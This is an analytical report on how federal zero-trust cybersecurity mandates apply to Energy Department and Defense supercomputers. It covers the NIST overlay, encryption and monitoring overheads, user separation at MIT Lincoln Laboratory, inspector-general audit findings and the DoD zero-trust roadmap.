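| Control | Ordinary demand | Supercomputer guidance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-4, shared resources | Stop data leaking between users through shared hardware | Clear the memory of graphics processors before the next user gets them | Strengthens |
| IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), multi-factor login | Require more than one factor for every account | Require it on entry and when someone switches identity, but not necessarily between nodes | Mixed |
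| CM-7(5), approved software | Run only programs on an approved list | Users may run programs they wrote, if the machine's mission calls for it | Relaxes |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Scan systems for known flaws | Scanning one of several identical nodes may be enough | Relaxes |
| CP-9, backup | Back up user and system data | Put configuration and critical project data first, since copying everything may be infeasible | Relaxes |
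| CA-2(1), independent assessors | Have independent people test the controls | Assessors who know supercomputers will get better results | Explains |

M-22-09 leaves open whether researchers' own programs count as part of the agency's system, and the overlay's guidance on approved software helps with that question. The overlay accepts that a list of permitted programs may be impractical where users bring or write their own, and it limits SI-7, the control on software integrity, to software the site manages. A laboratory could use this distinction between site and user software to argue that M-22-09's application testing covers its web portal but not a physicist's simulation, though OMB has not endorsed that reading.

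### Zero trust and M-22-09

The term "zero trust" does not appear in SP 800-223, the draft overlay, or the abstract and keywords of the final version. The specialists involved were aware of it. NIST lists a November 2024 conference session on implementing zero trust on supercomputers. At the May 2025 workshop, Lowell Wofford of Amazon, who co-wrote the 2024 guide, was due to speak on zero trust, and Yang Guo had a separate slot on the overlay. The omission may reflect the overlay's purpose of adapting the moderate baseline, which dates from 2020, before the White House mandate.

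Following the overlay does not by itself satisfy M-22-09. The draft states that NIST's guidelines do not alter the authority of OMB's director, so an overlay cannot excuse an agency from an OMB memorandum. The two also differ in substance:

- The overlay requires multi-factor login but does not say that it must resist phishing. Centres that normally use federal smart cards may also accept "alternate forms of MFA for external users". A centre could therefore follow the overlay with the typed codes that M-22-09 bans for staff, contractors and partners.
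- Malware protection can vary by zone under the overlay if it slows the machine. M-22-09 requires endpoint agents across the agency and makes no exception for lost speed.
- The overlay's allowance for unencrypted internal traffic does not exclude web traffic. M-22-09 requires HTTPS even inside an agency's network, so a centre that applied the allowance to an internal web service would break the OMB rule.
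- Separate networks and zones could form part of an agency's plan to isolate its environments, which M-22-09 also requires. They would not isolate one researcher's job from another's.

The overlay may be more useful to a laboratory that wants an exception. M-22-09 and Order 205.1D both leave room to argue that encrypting MPI traffic is impractical, and the laboratory can now cite a NIST publication in support. An authorizing official might accept that more readily than the laboratory's own opinion, but could still ask for measurements from the laboratory's machine, since the overlay says only that encryption may not be practical.

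### Who has to use it

The overlay is not binding on its own. NIST wrote it as a guideline under FISMA, and agencies can adapt a baseline without it or with another overlay. NIST's *Control Overlay Repository* (2016), for example, lets governments, companies and universities share overlays they have written.

An agency can make the overlay binding on its own sites. At an Energy Department laboratory, the programme office could put it in its cybersecurity plan, or the contracting officer could direct the laboratory to follow it. Without either step, a dispute over whether the laboratory must follow the overlay would resemble the one over whether M-22-09 binds contractors directly. The laboratory would have a stronger case that it is not bound by the overlay, because the final version came out two years after Order 205.1D and is clearly a new external policy.

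Use of the overlay is voluntary outside government. University centres that handle controlled unclassified information may have more reason to follow SP 800-171, NIST's separate requirements for protecting such data outside federal systems. Kyle Earley of the Ohio Supercomputer Center, who co-wrote the overlay, was scheduled to speak at the workshop about his centre's progress towards complying with SP 800-171.

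Like other NIST guidelines, the overlay does not cover El Capitan or other classified machines by default, even though staff from all three nuclear weapons laboratories helped write it. An unclassified machine with a high impact rating would need additional controls, because the overlay starts from the moderate baseline.

The draft also says that a supercomputer supporting "multi-tenancy" may need its own overlay. It does not define the term, which usually means that separate organisations share one system. Frontier and Perlmutter both serve researchers from many institutions, so on a broad reading of the term, the open-science machines would need more than SP 800-234 provides.

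## Encryption, user separation and monitoring inside the machine

Supercomputer operators often object that zero-trust safeguards would slow their machines too much. Published tests support this objection for some safeguards but not others. Encryption slows the machines less than it used to, now that network cards and graphics processors can handle it.

Department of Energy Order 205.1D allows for speed concerns in only one of the two most disputed requirements. It requires encryption of data in storage and in transit "if technically feasible", but it requires an endpoint agent "on all endpoints" without that condition. A laboratory that keeps agents off its compute nodes would therefore need a waiver, unless it relies on the order's attachment for contractors, which omits both clauses. The order also calls for antivirus software and intrusion prevention on "Federal system endpoints", a phrase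 that may not cover contractor-run machines.

### Encrypting traffic between nodes

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) transfers data directly between nodes' memories. It is fast because the network cards do the work while the processors keep calculating. If software encrypts the messages, a processor has to handle every byte. The sender encrypts the data and adds a tag that reveals tampering, and the receiver checks the tag and decrypts the data. For large messages, the added processing time grows with size, while for small ones most of it is a fixed amount spent setting up the cipher.

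Early tests suggested that encrypting messages between nodes could slow communication substantially. *CryptMPI* (2020) describes a version of MPI that encrypts messages in software. In one test with 4-megabyte messages, a simple method added 755 percent to the unencrypted time and an optimised one added 38 percent. In a grid calculation on 112 nodes of Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, communication between nodes took 79 percent longer with the simple method and 12.3 percent longer with the optimised one. The whole job slows by a smaller percentage, because communication is only part of its running time.

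Newer designs move encryption off the processor. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) presents a network card that encrypts RDMA traffic as it passes through, adding 25 nanoseconds of delay. A million such delays in a row would add a fortieth of a second to a job. An AMD server processor encrypted about 3,600 megabytes a second, less than a third of what a 100-gigabit link can carry. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) reports that programmable network switches can also encrypt RDMA traffic at high speed without using the nodes' processors, though data presumably still travels unencrypted from the node to the first switch. Both are research designs, and neither establishes how much encryption would slow an MPI job on thousands of nodes.

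#### Graphics processors

The most careful recent measurements come from AI hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested one server with eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. Each workload ran on the same disks and processors, once with Nvidia's confidential computing mode on and once with it off. This mode encrypts traffic between the graphics processors and is meant to stop even the server's administrator from reading the data. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in the result.

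| Workload or operation | Cost of encryption |
|---|---|
| Training a model on eight processors | 10 to 13 percent |
| Running a finished model, well configured | 1 to 3 percent |
| Running a finished model, poorly configured | 30 to 40 percent |
| Small write from one processor to another | 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7 |

Calculation hardly slowed. In training, all of the slowdown came from the encrypted exchanges in which the processors combine their results. Asad and Grunseid report a 10 percent loss of speed in the main type of exchange, called all-reduce, but their figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, which is 16 percent. They did not measure traffic between servers, where the slowdown would matter most for a supercomputer.

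A year earlier, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that the same kind of protection made each training step on four graphics processors take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages cut the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. They explain that the processors pass data around a ring, and each one encrypts what it sends and checks what it receives in every round. A ring of *n* processors needs 2(*n* − 1) rounds, so four processors need 6 and a thousand would need 1,998. Large machines can use other patterns with fewer rounds.

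The two studies used different software and divided the training work differently, so better hardware may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the range from 10 percent to more than fortyfold shows that whether encryption is too slow depends on the equipment and settings. A laboratory whose network cards cannot encrypt has a good argument that encryption is infeasible on its current machine, but the argument will be weaker for its next machine, because the laboratory could ask vendors for cards that can encrypt.

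### Encrypting files

Lustre, a parallel file system common on supercomputers, can encrypt files on the compute node before they reach the storage servers. According to slides by its developer, Whamcloud (2024), version 2.15 can encrypt both file contents and names, although name encryption is off by default. If only the contents are encrypted, a rogue computer that connected to the storage could not read them but could still learn something from the file names.

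The raw speed of encryption is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the nodes share the work. Asad and Grunseid report that one core of a recent Intel processor can encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes a second. If Frontier's 9,408 nodes together read 5 terabytes a second, each node would decrypt about 0.53 gigabytes a second, or roughly 4 percent of one such core's capacity. This estimate is rough, since Lustre may use a different cipher and jobs that open millions of small files would spend more time on set-up.

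Keys are a harder problem because an unattended job needs its key on the node while it runs. An intruder with root access could take the key or read the files as the job does. Encrypting the interconnect has the same limitation, because the data is readable in the node's memory before the network card encrypts it. Either kind of encryption would stop someone who tapped a cable or stole a disk, but not someone with a stolen administrator account on the node in use.

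### Endpoint agents and synchronised jobs

An endpoint agent monitors programs' requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file, start another program or connect to another computer. On Linux, many monitoring tools now use eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares ways of collecting this information and rates eBPF as the only one that fully meets its tests of efficiency, visibility and safety.

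How much monitoring slows a program depends on how often the program calls the kernel. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured slowdowns of 4 to 28 percent on a 256-core AMD node in worst-case tests that made one kind of call continuously. Their separate controlled study found slowdowns of 0.33 percent for jobs that mostly calculate and 3.87 percent for jobs that mostly read and write. They tested a research tool, whereas commercial agents may also scan files and send reports over the network. There seems to be no public test of a commercial agent on a supercomputer's compute nodes.

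Even a tiny slowdown on individual nodes can become a large one for a synchronised job. If an agent pauses each node for one millisecond every second, at a random moment, each node loses only 0.1 percent of its time. But some jobs run in steps, and no node can begin the next step until all have finished the last. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, each node has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted during a step, so the chance that at least one of *n* nodes is interrupted is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Every interrupted step takes 11 milliseconds instead of 10.

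| Nodes in the job | Steps with at least one interruption | Slowdown of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

If this happened across all of Frontier, the lost work would equal the output of about 850 nodes. Real jobs often have some slack, and many synchronise less often.

Simulations based on real systems show the same effect. *Noise in the Clouds* (2022) models an operation in which every node exchanges a 16-byte message with others in several rounds. With about 16,000 nodes on a simulated system like Daint, a Swiss supercomputer, small interruptions by the operating system doubled the operation's time, and irregular network delays nearly quadrupled it. Across all the systems in the study, which included commercial clouds, the median time rose by up to 2 times on 1,000 nodes and up to 10 times on 16,000. These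 figures apply to one operation, not to a whole job.

The operators' objection is therefore sound for an ordinary agent on compute nodes, but sites could reduce the slowdown. In the example, if every agent paused its node at the same moment, only one step in a hundred would be late and the job would slow by 0.1 percent whatever its size. A site could also reserve one core per node for the agent, or run the heavier checks between jobs. The objection hardly applies to login nodes or management servers, because no synchronised job is waiting for them. An intruder has to pass through some of those computers to do serious damage, so an agent would also be most useful there.

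On compute nodes, a monitoring agent might record that two programs connected but would miss the RDMA transfers that followed, because those transfers bypass the kernel.

### User separation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

MIT Lincoln Laboratory configures its supercomputers so that each user seems to have the machine to themselves, and so that a faulty or hostile program can do little harm outside its owner's account. It does this instead of trying to make researchers' programs secure. The laboratory works under an Air Force contract, so its example shows that this approach is possible, but not that the Energy Department's laboratories use it.

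Prout and colleagues describe several layers of separation between users. A Linux setting hides other users' processes, and a scheduler setting hides their jobs. The Linux setting protected the laboratory in advance against a 2020 flaw in Slurm, a widely used scheduler. The scheduler also gives each compute node to one user at a time. If a job leaves part of a node free, only that user's other jobs may fill it. This wastes some capacity, but less than reserving a node for each job would. It also prevents a program that runs out of memory from crashing another user's work. Users can log in to a compute node only while one of their jobs is running there.

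File sharing is equally strict. On most Linux systems, the owner of a file can open it to everyone. At Lincoln, a modified kernel prevents this, even if the user explicitly asks for it. The administrator account owns the top level of each home directory, so users cannot open those directories to everyone either. People share files through approved project groups, and a "data steward", usually the project leader, approves each member. Some researchers find this bureaucratic. It adds administrative work but does not slow computing.

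#### A firewall that checks users

An ordinary firewall allows or blocks traffic according to the addresses and port numbers of the computers involved. That is little use inside a supercomputer, where a researcher's new program may run on any node and use almost any port. Lincoln's firewall instead checks who owns the programs at each end:

1. A program on one node tries to connect to a program on another.
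2. The receiving node holds the first packet and asks both nodes which user owns each program.
3. It allows the connection if the owner is the same, or if the connecting user belongs to the group that the receiving program has chosen to admit.
4. Linux remembers the decision and lets later packets through without another check.

In *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016) measured how the firewall affected network performance on a cluster with 10-gigabit Ethernet. They saw no perceptible difference in large transfers over a single connection. Programs that opened 1,000 new connections per thread and sent one byte over each took about 90 percent longer with up to seven threads, and the slowdown grew sharply from eight. Storing information about connections in advance cut the slowdown to about 35 percent with up to five threads, but did not help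 beyond eight.

These figures are ten years old and come from a slower network than today's supercomputers use. The pattern should still hold, because the firewall checks only the first packet of each connection. It should hardly slow a simulation that opens its connections at the start and keeps them for hours, but it could badly slow a database that opens thousands of brief ones.

The firewall also controls most RDMA traffic, because most programs use an ordinary network connection to set up their direct transfers. It does not control transfers that programs set up through InfiniBand's own connection manager.

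### The Science DMZ and monitoring at the edge

A separate problem is that office firewalls can slow data entering and leaving the machine. They handle many small flows, and a single huge one can overflow their memory and make them drop packets. The sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down, and over a long distance it takes a while to speed up again.

A standard approximation for the traditional version of TCP, the protocol that carries most such transfers, gives the maximum speed as:

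speed ≈ (packet size ÷ round-trip time) × (1.22 ÷ √loss rate)

With 9,000-byte packets, a 50-millisecond round trip across the United States and one lost packet in 100,000, the limit is just over half a gigabit a second. At that rate, a 10-terabyte dataset takes about 40 hours to transfer, compared with 13 minutes on a loss-free 100-gigabit link. Newer versions of TCP recover faster, and transfer programs can open several connections at once, but preventing the loss works better.

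A Science DMZ does this by placing the data transfer nodes near the outer edge of the laboratory's network, on a path without an ordinary firewall. Routers there check traffic against short lists of permitted addresses and services, which they can do at full speed. The transfer nodes run little besides transfer software, so an attacker has fewer programs to exploit. Encrypting the transfers puts some of the load back on the processor. Kfoury, Gomez and colleagues tested GridFTP, a common research transfer program, over a 100-gigabit link, and they describe that load as a major challenge for fast scientific transfers.

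The NIST overlay allows a site to use separate computers to check a copy of the traffic for signs of attack, instead of putting a firewall in the path. These computers can detect repeated password guesses or a connection to a known criminal server, and have the router block the address. They cannot read encrypted SSH sessions, but they can still see who connected, when and how much data moved. Unusual transfers are hard to judge, because a researcher who suddenly sends 50 terabytes to another country may be doing what the project requires.

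Edge monitoring fits the contractor's duties better than endpoint agents do, because a laboratory could build much of the required baseline of normal network behaviour at the edge. But traffic between compute nodes never reaches the edge, so an intruder who is already inside can move between nodes without being detected there.

### What a thief could still reach

| Safeguard | What it stops or limits | What it leaves open |
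|---|---|---|
| Hidden processes and jobs | Users spying on each other's commands and job names | File names in shared temporary directories |
| One user per compute node | Attacks on another user's job through a shared node | Login and transfer nodes, which many people still share |
| Enforced file permissions | Sharing outside approved groups, by accident or design | Everything the stolen account's owner may read |
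| User-based firewall | Connections to another user's programs | RDMA connections set up by InfiniBand's own method |
| Clearing graphics processors between jobs | Reading data left by the previous user | Data from a job that is still running |
| Science DMZ | Attacks on services that the transfer nodes do not offer | A thief with a valid login |
| Edge monitoring | Password guessing and contact with known hostile addresses | Movement between nodes and the contents of encrypted sessions |

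A thief who steals a physicist's login to a machine with all these safeguards can read and damage the physicist's files, including those of shared projects, and use up those projects' computing time. But the thief can't see or reach other users' programs or most compute nodes. On a more open machine, the thief could study other people's processes and try to connect to their programs, which makes it easier to find a weakness.

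A stolen administrator account defeats nearly all of this. Root access overrides process hiding and file permissions, and lets an intruder turn off the clearing of graphics processors. The firewall is also vulnerable because it relies on each node to report correctly who owns a program. In the 2016 design, a node accepts these reports if they come from an approved address and a type of port that only administrators can use. An intruder with root access on one approved node could therefore run a false reporting service and pose as any user.

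Support accounts without full administrator rights also carry some of this risk. At Lincoln, selected support staff can lift the process-hiding rule for themselves or make files readable by everyone, because they need these powers to solve users' problems. A stolen support account would therefore be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary researcher's.

An endpoint agent is one of the few safeguards here that might catch a thief with root access. The thief can switch it off, but it may already have sent a warning to a server outside the machine. Nvidia's confidential computing mode is meant to protect data even from the administrator, but Asad and Grunseid tested only its speed, not its resistance to attack.

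### Zero trust or another perimeter

Defenders of these substitutes can point out that Lincoln's scheduling shrinks the zone of implicit trust from a whole supercomputer to the nodes one person is using. Its firewall bases decisions on who owns a program rather than where it is running, which is closer to the NIST design than many office networks get. The program that makes those decisions acts as a policy decision point, and the Linux filter that holds packets acts as an enforcement point. Order 205.1D also requires every user and program to have the fewest privileges necessary, and user separation does much to meet that requirement.

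Critics can answer that the substitutes still depend on location. The firewall trusts a node because of its address, MPI messages remain unencrypted because the network is private, and monitoring is done at the network's edge, as in older defences. An intruder who already has administrator rights can move between the small zones as if they were one large zone. None of these safeguards rechecks during a long job whether its owner should still have access.

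The defenders have the better case that user separation protects against a stolen ordinary account, which is the more likely theft on an open-science machine with thousands of outside users. The critics are right that the Science DMZ and edge monitoring, though useful, are perimeter defenses. They are also right that user separation doesn't solve the problem of stolen administrator accounts, but neither would encrypting every message and file. Requiring stronger logins for administrators and installing security software on the computers they use would help more and barely slow running jobs.

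## What inspectors found at Energy Department sites

Most public information about how the laboratories meet the zero-trust rules comes from the laboratories themselves. The main independent check comes from the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General, which FISMA requires to evaluate the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year. GAO also follows the department's progress. The public versions of both offices' recent reports do not discuss supercomputers separately.

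### The August 2025 evaluation

The most detailed of these reports is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), which covers fiscal year 2024. The office tested security at 29 locations, including sites under the NNSA and the department's science programmes. It scanned networks for known flaws, tested individual safeguards and checked whether sites had fixed earlier problems. At six locations, the accounting firm KPMG also used 37 standard questions to rate the security programme.

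The office left out the names of the sites and many details of the weaknesses because the information is sensitive. It also chose systems by judgement rather than at random, and warned that the results may not represent the whole department. The evaluation can therefore show that a problem exists somewhere in the department, but not how common it is or whether Oak Ridge or Berkeley Lab has it.

Sites had closed 19 of the 63 recommendations left over from earlier years, or 30 percent. The share was 62 percent a year earlier, 38 percent in fiscal 2022 and 77 percent in fiscal 2021. Timing may explain part of the latest drop, since three sites had not finished their fixes and asked the office not to retest them.

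The office also issued 79 new recommendations, about twice as many as the year before. Some of them came from separate reviews, such as one on ransomware, so the increase may partly reflect how much the office examined. At the end of the year, 120 recommendations were still open.

#### Systems on a withdrawn rulebook

Four of the six rated sites had not fully moved to Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue of security controls. At those four, 82 of 101 systems still used Revision 4, which NIST withdrew in September 2021. Agencies normally have one year to adopt a new revision. At least 57 of the 82 systems handled controlled unclassified information, and at least 46 of those held personal data.

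These figures cover only the sites that were behind, so they do not show that four-fifths of the department's systems are out of date. It is also unclear how many supercomputers the 101 systems include. A single "system" can be very large; Berkeley Lab, for instance, authorises NERSC as one enclave. But NIST's new overlay would be hard to apply to a supercomputer still on Revision 4, because the overlay tailors the 2020 baseline.

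Officials at the four sites blamed limited resources, more urgent weaknesses and other improvements already under way.

### Ratings at six sites

KPMG rated each site on a five-level scale:

1. Ad hoc: the site has no formal policy, and staff deal with problems as they arise.
2. Defined: the site has a written policy but does not follow it consistently.
3. Consistently implemented: the site follows its policy but does not properly measure how well it works.
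4. Managed and measurable: the site collects such measurements and uses them to make changes.
5. Optimized: the practice is routine, and the site regularly updates it as threats and needs change.

OMB counts level 4 or above as effective, but CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) allows inspectors general to call an agency's programme effective at a lower level if that level suits the agency's risks.

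The questions closest to zero trust produced these ratings, with letters in place of the sites' names:

| Subject | A | B | C | D | E | F | Sites at level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login for ordinary users | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Phishing-resistant login for privileged users | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Control of privileged accounts | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
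| Encryption and related protection of sensitive data | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Defences against data theft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Login is clearly the strongest area. The contrast is sharpest at Site D, which is at level 4 for both kinds of login but level 1 for control of privileged accounts and defences against data theft. A thief would have trouble logging in there with a stolen password, but there might be little to stop one who got in another way.

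#### Login scores and one-time codes

The high login scores seem to conflict with the one-time codes that NERSC, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore still accept. The simplest explanation is that the six sites may not include those laboratories. The wording of the question may also explain the scores. In the fiscal 2025 version, a site reaches level 4 for ordinary users when all of them use "strong authentication mechanisms" on "applicable" systems. A laboratory could perhaps still score 4 if it gave its employees smart cards for email and office applications but treated the supercomputer's outside users as a separate case.

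KPMG used the fiscal 2023–2024 questions, and the descriptions of each level may have differed slightly. Either way, a site-wide score of 4 is weak evidence about how a university physicist logs in to the site's supercomputer.

#### Low scores for network defence

None of the six sites reached level 4 for defences against data theft, but they did not all have the same problem. Under the fiscal 2025 descriptions, a level 3 site monitors traffic in both directions, checks outgoing traffic for hidden transfers and uses endpoint agents consistently. To reach level 4, it must also measure how well these defences work and run exercises that simulate data theft. Sites C, E and F may therefore have had reasonable defences that they had not properly tested.

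The DOE Office of Inspector General found more basic gaps at Sites A, B and D, which either had not set up all the required logging or had no formal policy on preventing data theft.

The level 3 description also fits research networks badly because it calls for all traffic to pass through a web content filter. On a literal reading, a laboratory with a Science DMZ could fall short of level 3 even if it inspected a copy of every transfer.

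The encryption question covers personal and other sensitive data, and it combines encryption with limits on removable media and the wiping of discarded disks. A site could therefore score badly because of careless handling of USB drives, and a good score would be little evidence that MPI messages between compute nodes are encrypted.

### What the tests turned up

In technical tests, firewalls at four locations had rules that allowed more access than necessary, which an intruder could have used. One of the sites had 66 such rules. None of the four had a process for reviewing its rules regularly.

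At another site, nine multifunction devices and a remote access controller's interface still had their default credentials and accepted connections without a proper login. On a supercomputer, NIST's guide would put such a controller on the separate administrators' network. The same site had web servers and five file shares that let anonymous users access directories with sensitive information.

Patching got worse at one location between two rounds of tests. In fiscal 2023, the office found more than 510 vulnerabilities from missing updates on 10 of 15 servers. A year later, it found 660 on 17 of 18 servers. At a different location, 58 of 62 workstations ran software its makers no longer supported.

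Inspectors also found problems with privileged accounts. One site gave such accounts to 10 general users, who could then alter one of its applications. It also let three developers change a live system without prior approval. At another site, 13 of 25 sampled privileged users had not completed their specialised training in the past year but still had working accounts. The security team there lacked the authority to disable those accounts.

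These are mostly failures of routine security, and a site could fix them without slowing a supercomputer. They matter for zero trust because they make lateral movement easier.

#### Missing paperwork

Several findings concern how officials accept risk. At one site, an application could not enforce all the password rules. Staff told inspectors that the authorizing official knew about this, but could not produce evidence that anyone had formally accepted the risk. Even a complete list of waivers might therefore understate how often sites depart from requirements.

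Officials had last authorised another system in 2014, although they were supposed to renew the authorisation every three years. They began a renewal in fiscal 2017 but did not finish it, partly because they had decided to retire the system. It was still running when the inspectors arrived. Another site had tested only 18 percent of the controls on a system with a high impact rating.

One location broke a NIST rule by following its programme office's cybersecurity plan. The plan directed it to base its deadlines for fixing flaws on the date it discovered them, but NIST wants organisations to prioritise by the date the update came out, which can be much earlier.

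### Management's replies

Management accepted 75 of the 79 new recommendations. Officials at two sites rejected the other four, though management noted that two of the four had recently been closed. The office stood by all four because it considered its test results sufficient support. It had not checked any of the fixes management reported because they came too late for its tests.

The department also reported that it had updated Order 205.1D, joined CISA testing programmes and opened an office to improve its compliance with FISMA. It said that multi-factor authentication, encryption, endpoint detection and logging would remain priorities "until compliance is achieved", which implies that it had not yet complied. The inspectors credited these efforts with helping the department adopt zero-trust principles, but they did not score it against the 19 tasks in M-22-09.

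### The fiscal 2025 reviews

The next year's results are much less detailed. The public part of the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), a March management letter, lists 33 findings, 13 of them repeats from earlier years. The office was already tracking three of the repeats in other reports. It made 73 recommendations for the other 30 findings, close to the previous year's 79. Management at two locations rejected nine recommendations, and the office again left them open.

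KPMG separately found a "significant deficiency" in access controls over the department's financial systems. The office attributed access problems partly to managers who had not identified or responded to the risks of unnecessary access. It withheld the status of every finding on the grounds that this was controlled unclassified information, and the public part has no ratings by site. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether defences against data theft improved at sites A to F.

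This is unfortunate, because fiscal 2025 was the first year with questions written specifically to measure progress on zero trust. CISA lists two:

- How well does the organisation keep inventories of its data, including descriptions of what the data are?
- How well does it monitor the security of all the devices and other assets it owns or is associated with?

The second question could suit supercomputers fairly well. Level 4 requires automated endpoint monitoring on "all standard user devices", which seems to exclude compute nodes, and manual reviews of technology that automated tools cannot monitor adequately. A laboratory without monitoring agents on its compute nodes might still reach level 4 if its staff reviewed the nodes by hand.

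The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent agency within the department that regulates electricity, gas and oil, is one part of the department that does have public results for that year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) rates the commission's programme effective, with level 4 in the area that includes data inventories and level 5 in the area that includes asset monitoring. The review did not include technical vulnerability testing, and its results do not apply to the laboratories.

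### Contracts, money and authority

In a May 2026 audit for the DOE Office of Inspector General, KPMG looked for causes higher up in the department. The office published only a summary, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). KPMG found outdated contracts, policies and requirements, including the standard terms for contractors and subcontractors. This is consistent with how slowly Order 205.1D was added to Berkeley Lab's contract, although the summary does not name any laboratory.

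The department also lacked a complete inventory of its information systems, and it needed to do more to verify the information its offices and sites send to headquarters. Any department-wide figure for zero-trust progress that relies on this information deserves some caution. The department accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) describes why sites are slow to adopt new rules. Various contractors still assess their security against outdated requirements, and the office had reported the same problem in almost the same words two years earlier. Some sites take direction from their local federal site office but not from the department's chief information officer. Some site officials have resisted the chief information officer's efforts as "unfunded mandates" and prefer local solutions.

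The inspectors favour more central control and consider these local solutions a poor response to department-wide problems. But the sites' complaint about money is reasonable, since officials told the inspectors in many cases that new requirements came with too little funding or none. A laboratory that departs from headquarters' preferred approach may also be using the discretion that Order 205.1D allows, rather than resisting oversight.

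### GAO's recommendations

GAO's findings on the department are broader and mostly concern management. In June 2024, GAO had 27 open priority recommendations for the department, five of them on cybersecurity risks. It also wanted the NNSA to make clear to its management and operating contractors that they must monitor their subcontractors' security. By April 2025, the department had carried out three of the 27, partly by issuing a revised cybersecurity policy, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025).

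GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (May 2025) listed nine recommendations for the department's chief information officer. One was to develop a strategy for managing cybersecurity risk, a basic document that one might expect to come before a zero-trust plan.

The department had 270 open GAO recommendations of all kinds in June 2026, 24 of them priorities, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). In that letter, GAO urges the energy secretary to concentrate on nuclear modernisation, environmental liabilities and energy programmes, and mentions cybersecurity only as a government-wide risk. Four months later GAO found gaps in the department's zero-trust plan, so the letter's focus on other areas does not mean the department's cybersecurity was sound.

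## Defense and classified supercomputers

The Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DoW), has a more detailed zero-trust plan than the civilian agencies. OMB gave those agencies 19 tasks, while DoD has listed 91 activities for its organisations to complete by 30 September 2027 and another 61 for later. The plan covers the department's supercomputers, apparently with no version adapted to them. The classified machines at the nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the Energy Department and follow separate rules, which the White House rewrote in June 2026.

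### The reference architecture

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote version 2.0 of the DoD Zero Trust Reference Architecture in 2022. It has five tenets:

- Assume a hostile environment, and treat every user, device and network as untrusted.
- Presume that an intruder is already inside.
- Never trust, always verify.
- Scrutinise explicitly, so that access depends on several attributes and can change during a session.
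- Apply unified analytics, which means logging every transaction and analysing the logs together.

The Defense Department's zero-trust architecture has seven pillars: users, devices, applications and workloads, data, networks and environments, automation and orchestration, and visibility and analytics. CISA's model for civilian agencies treats the last two as capabilities that support its five pillars.

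Suppose an engineer at an air base wants to open an aircraft's maintenance records. In outline, the request goes through these steps:

1. The engineer logs in with a smart card, and the laptop proves its own identity with a digital certificate.
2. Software works out one level of confidence in the engineer and another in the laptop. A missing security update would lower the second but not the first.
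3. A decision point combines the two levels and compares the result with the threshold for those records.
4. Enforcement points in front of the application and the data let the request through or block it.
5. Each point sends its logs to a central analysis system. If the engineer starts behaving oddly, the confidence level falls and the session can end.

NIST's design also considers both user and device, but the Defense Department's version scores them separately and puts more emphasis on checks close to the data.

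A login node could fit this scheme fairly easily, but a running job has no person or laptop to score. The architecture provides for "non-person entities", meaning machines and programs with their own identities. In principle, a scheduler could give each job its own identity, with access to only one project's files. On most supercomputers, however, jobs run with all the permissions of the researcher who submitted them.

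### Target and advanced levels

The department's 2022 strategy sets a schedule for implementing the architecture. It divides the work into capabilities, such as continuous authentication, and each capability into activities. The activities for continuous authentication begin with a single check at login, then add periodic checks, and finally continuous ones.

The target level is the minimum needed to manage risks from known threats. It has 91 activities across 42 capabilities, according to DoD's *Zero Trust Execution Roadmap v1.1* (2024). The advanced level adds 61 activities and three capabilities, for a total of 152 activities and 45 capabilities. Organisations must reach the target level by the end of fiscal year 2027 and the advanced level by fiscal 2032.

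The roadmap offers three ways to adopt zero trust: upgrading existing systems, moving to a commercial cloud, or building a private cloud designed for it. Most organisations will probably combine them. An existing supercomputer would normally be upgraded, which the roadmap describes as potentially complex and costly. A centre buying a new machine could avoid some of that cost by putting the zero-trust requirements in the contract.

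The schedule had not visibly changed by late 2026. *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (DefenseScoop, 2025) reported that the department was preparing a second version of the strategy for release around March 2026, but that version does not seem to have appeared. In November, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) still gave the end of fiscal 2027 as the target-level deadline. The NSA had released guidelines in January for carrying out the target-level activities (NSA, 2026).

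Completing all 91 activities would not prove that a system is secure. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a reported break-in at Cloud One, a platform that the Air Force built on a zero-trust architecture. One source said the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, which manages the rest of the platform. The department has not confirmed the attack. John Kindervag, who coined the term "zero trust", told Bernstein that many people wrongly treat it as a checklist, but he did not comment on Cloud One.

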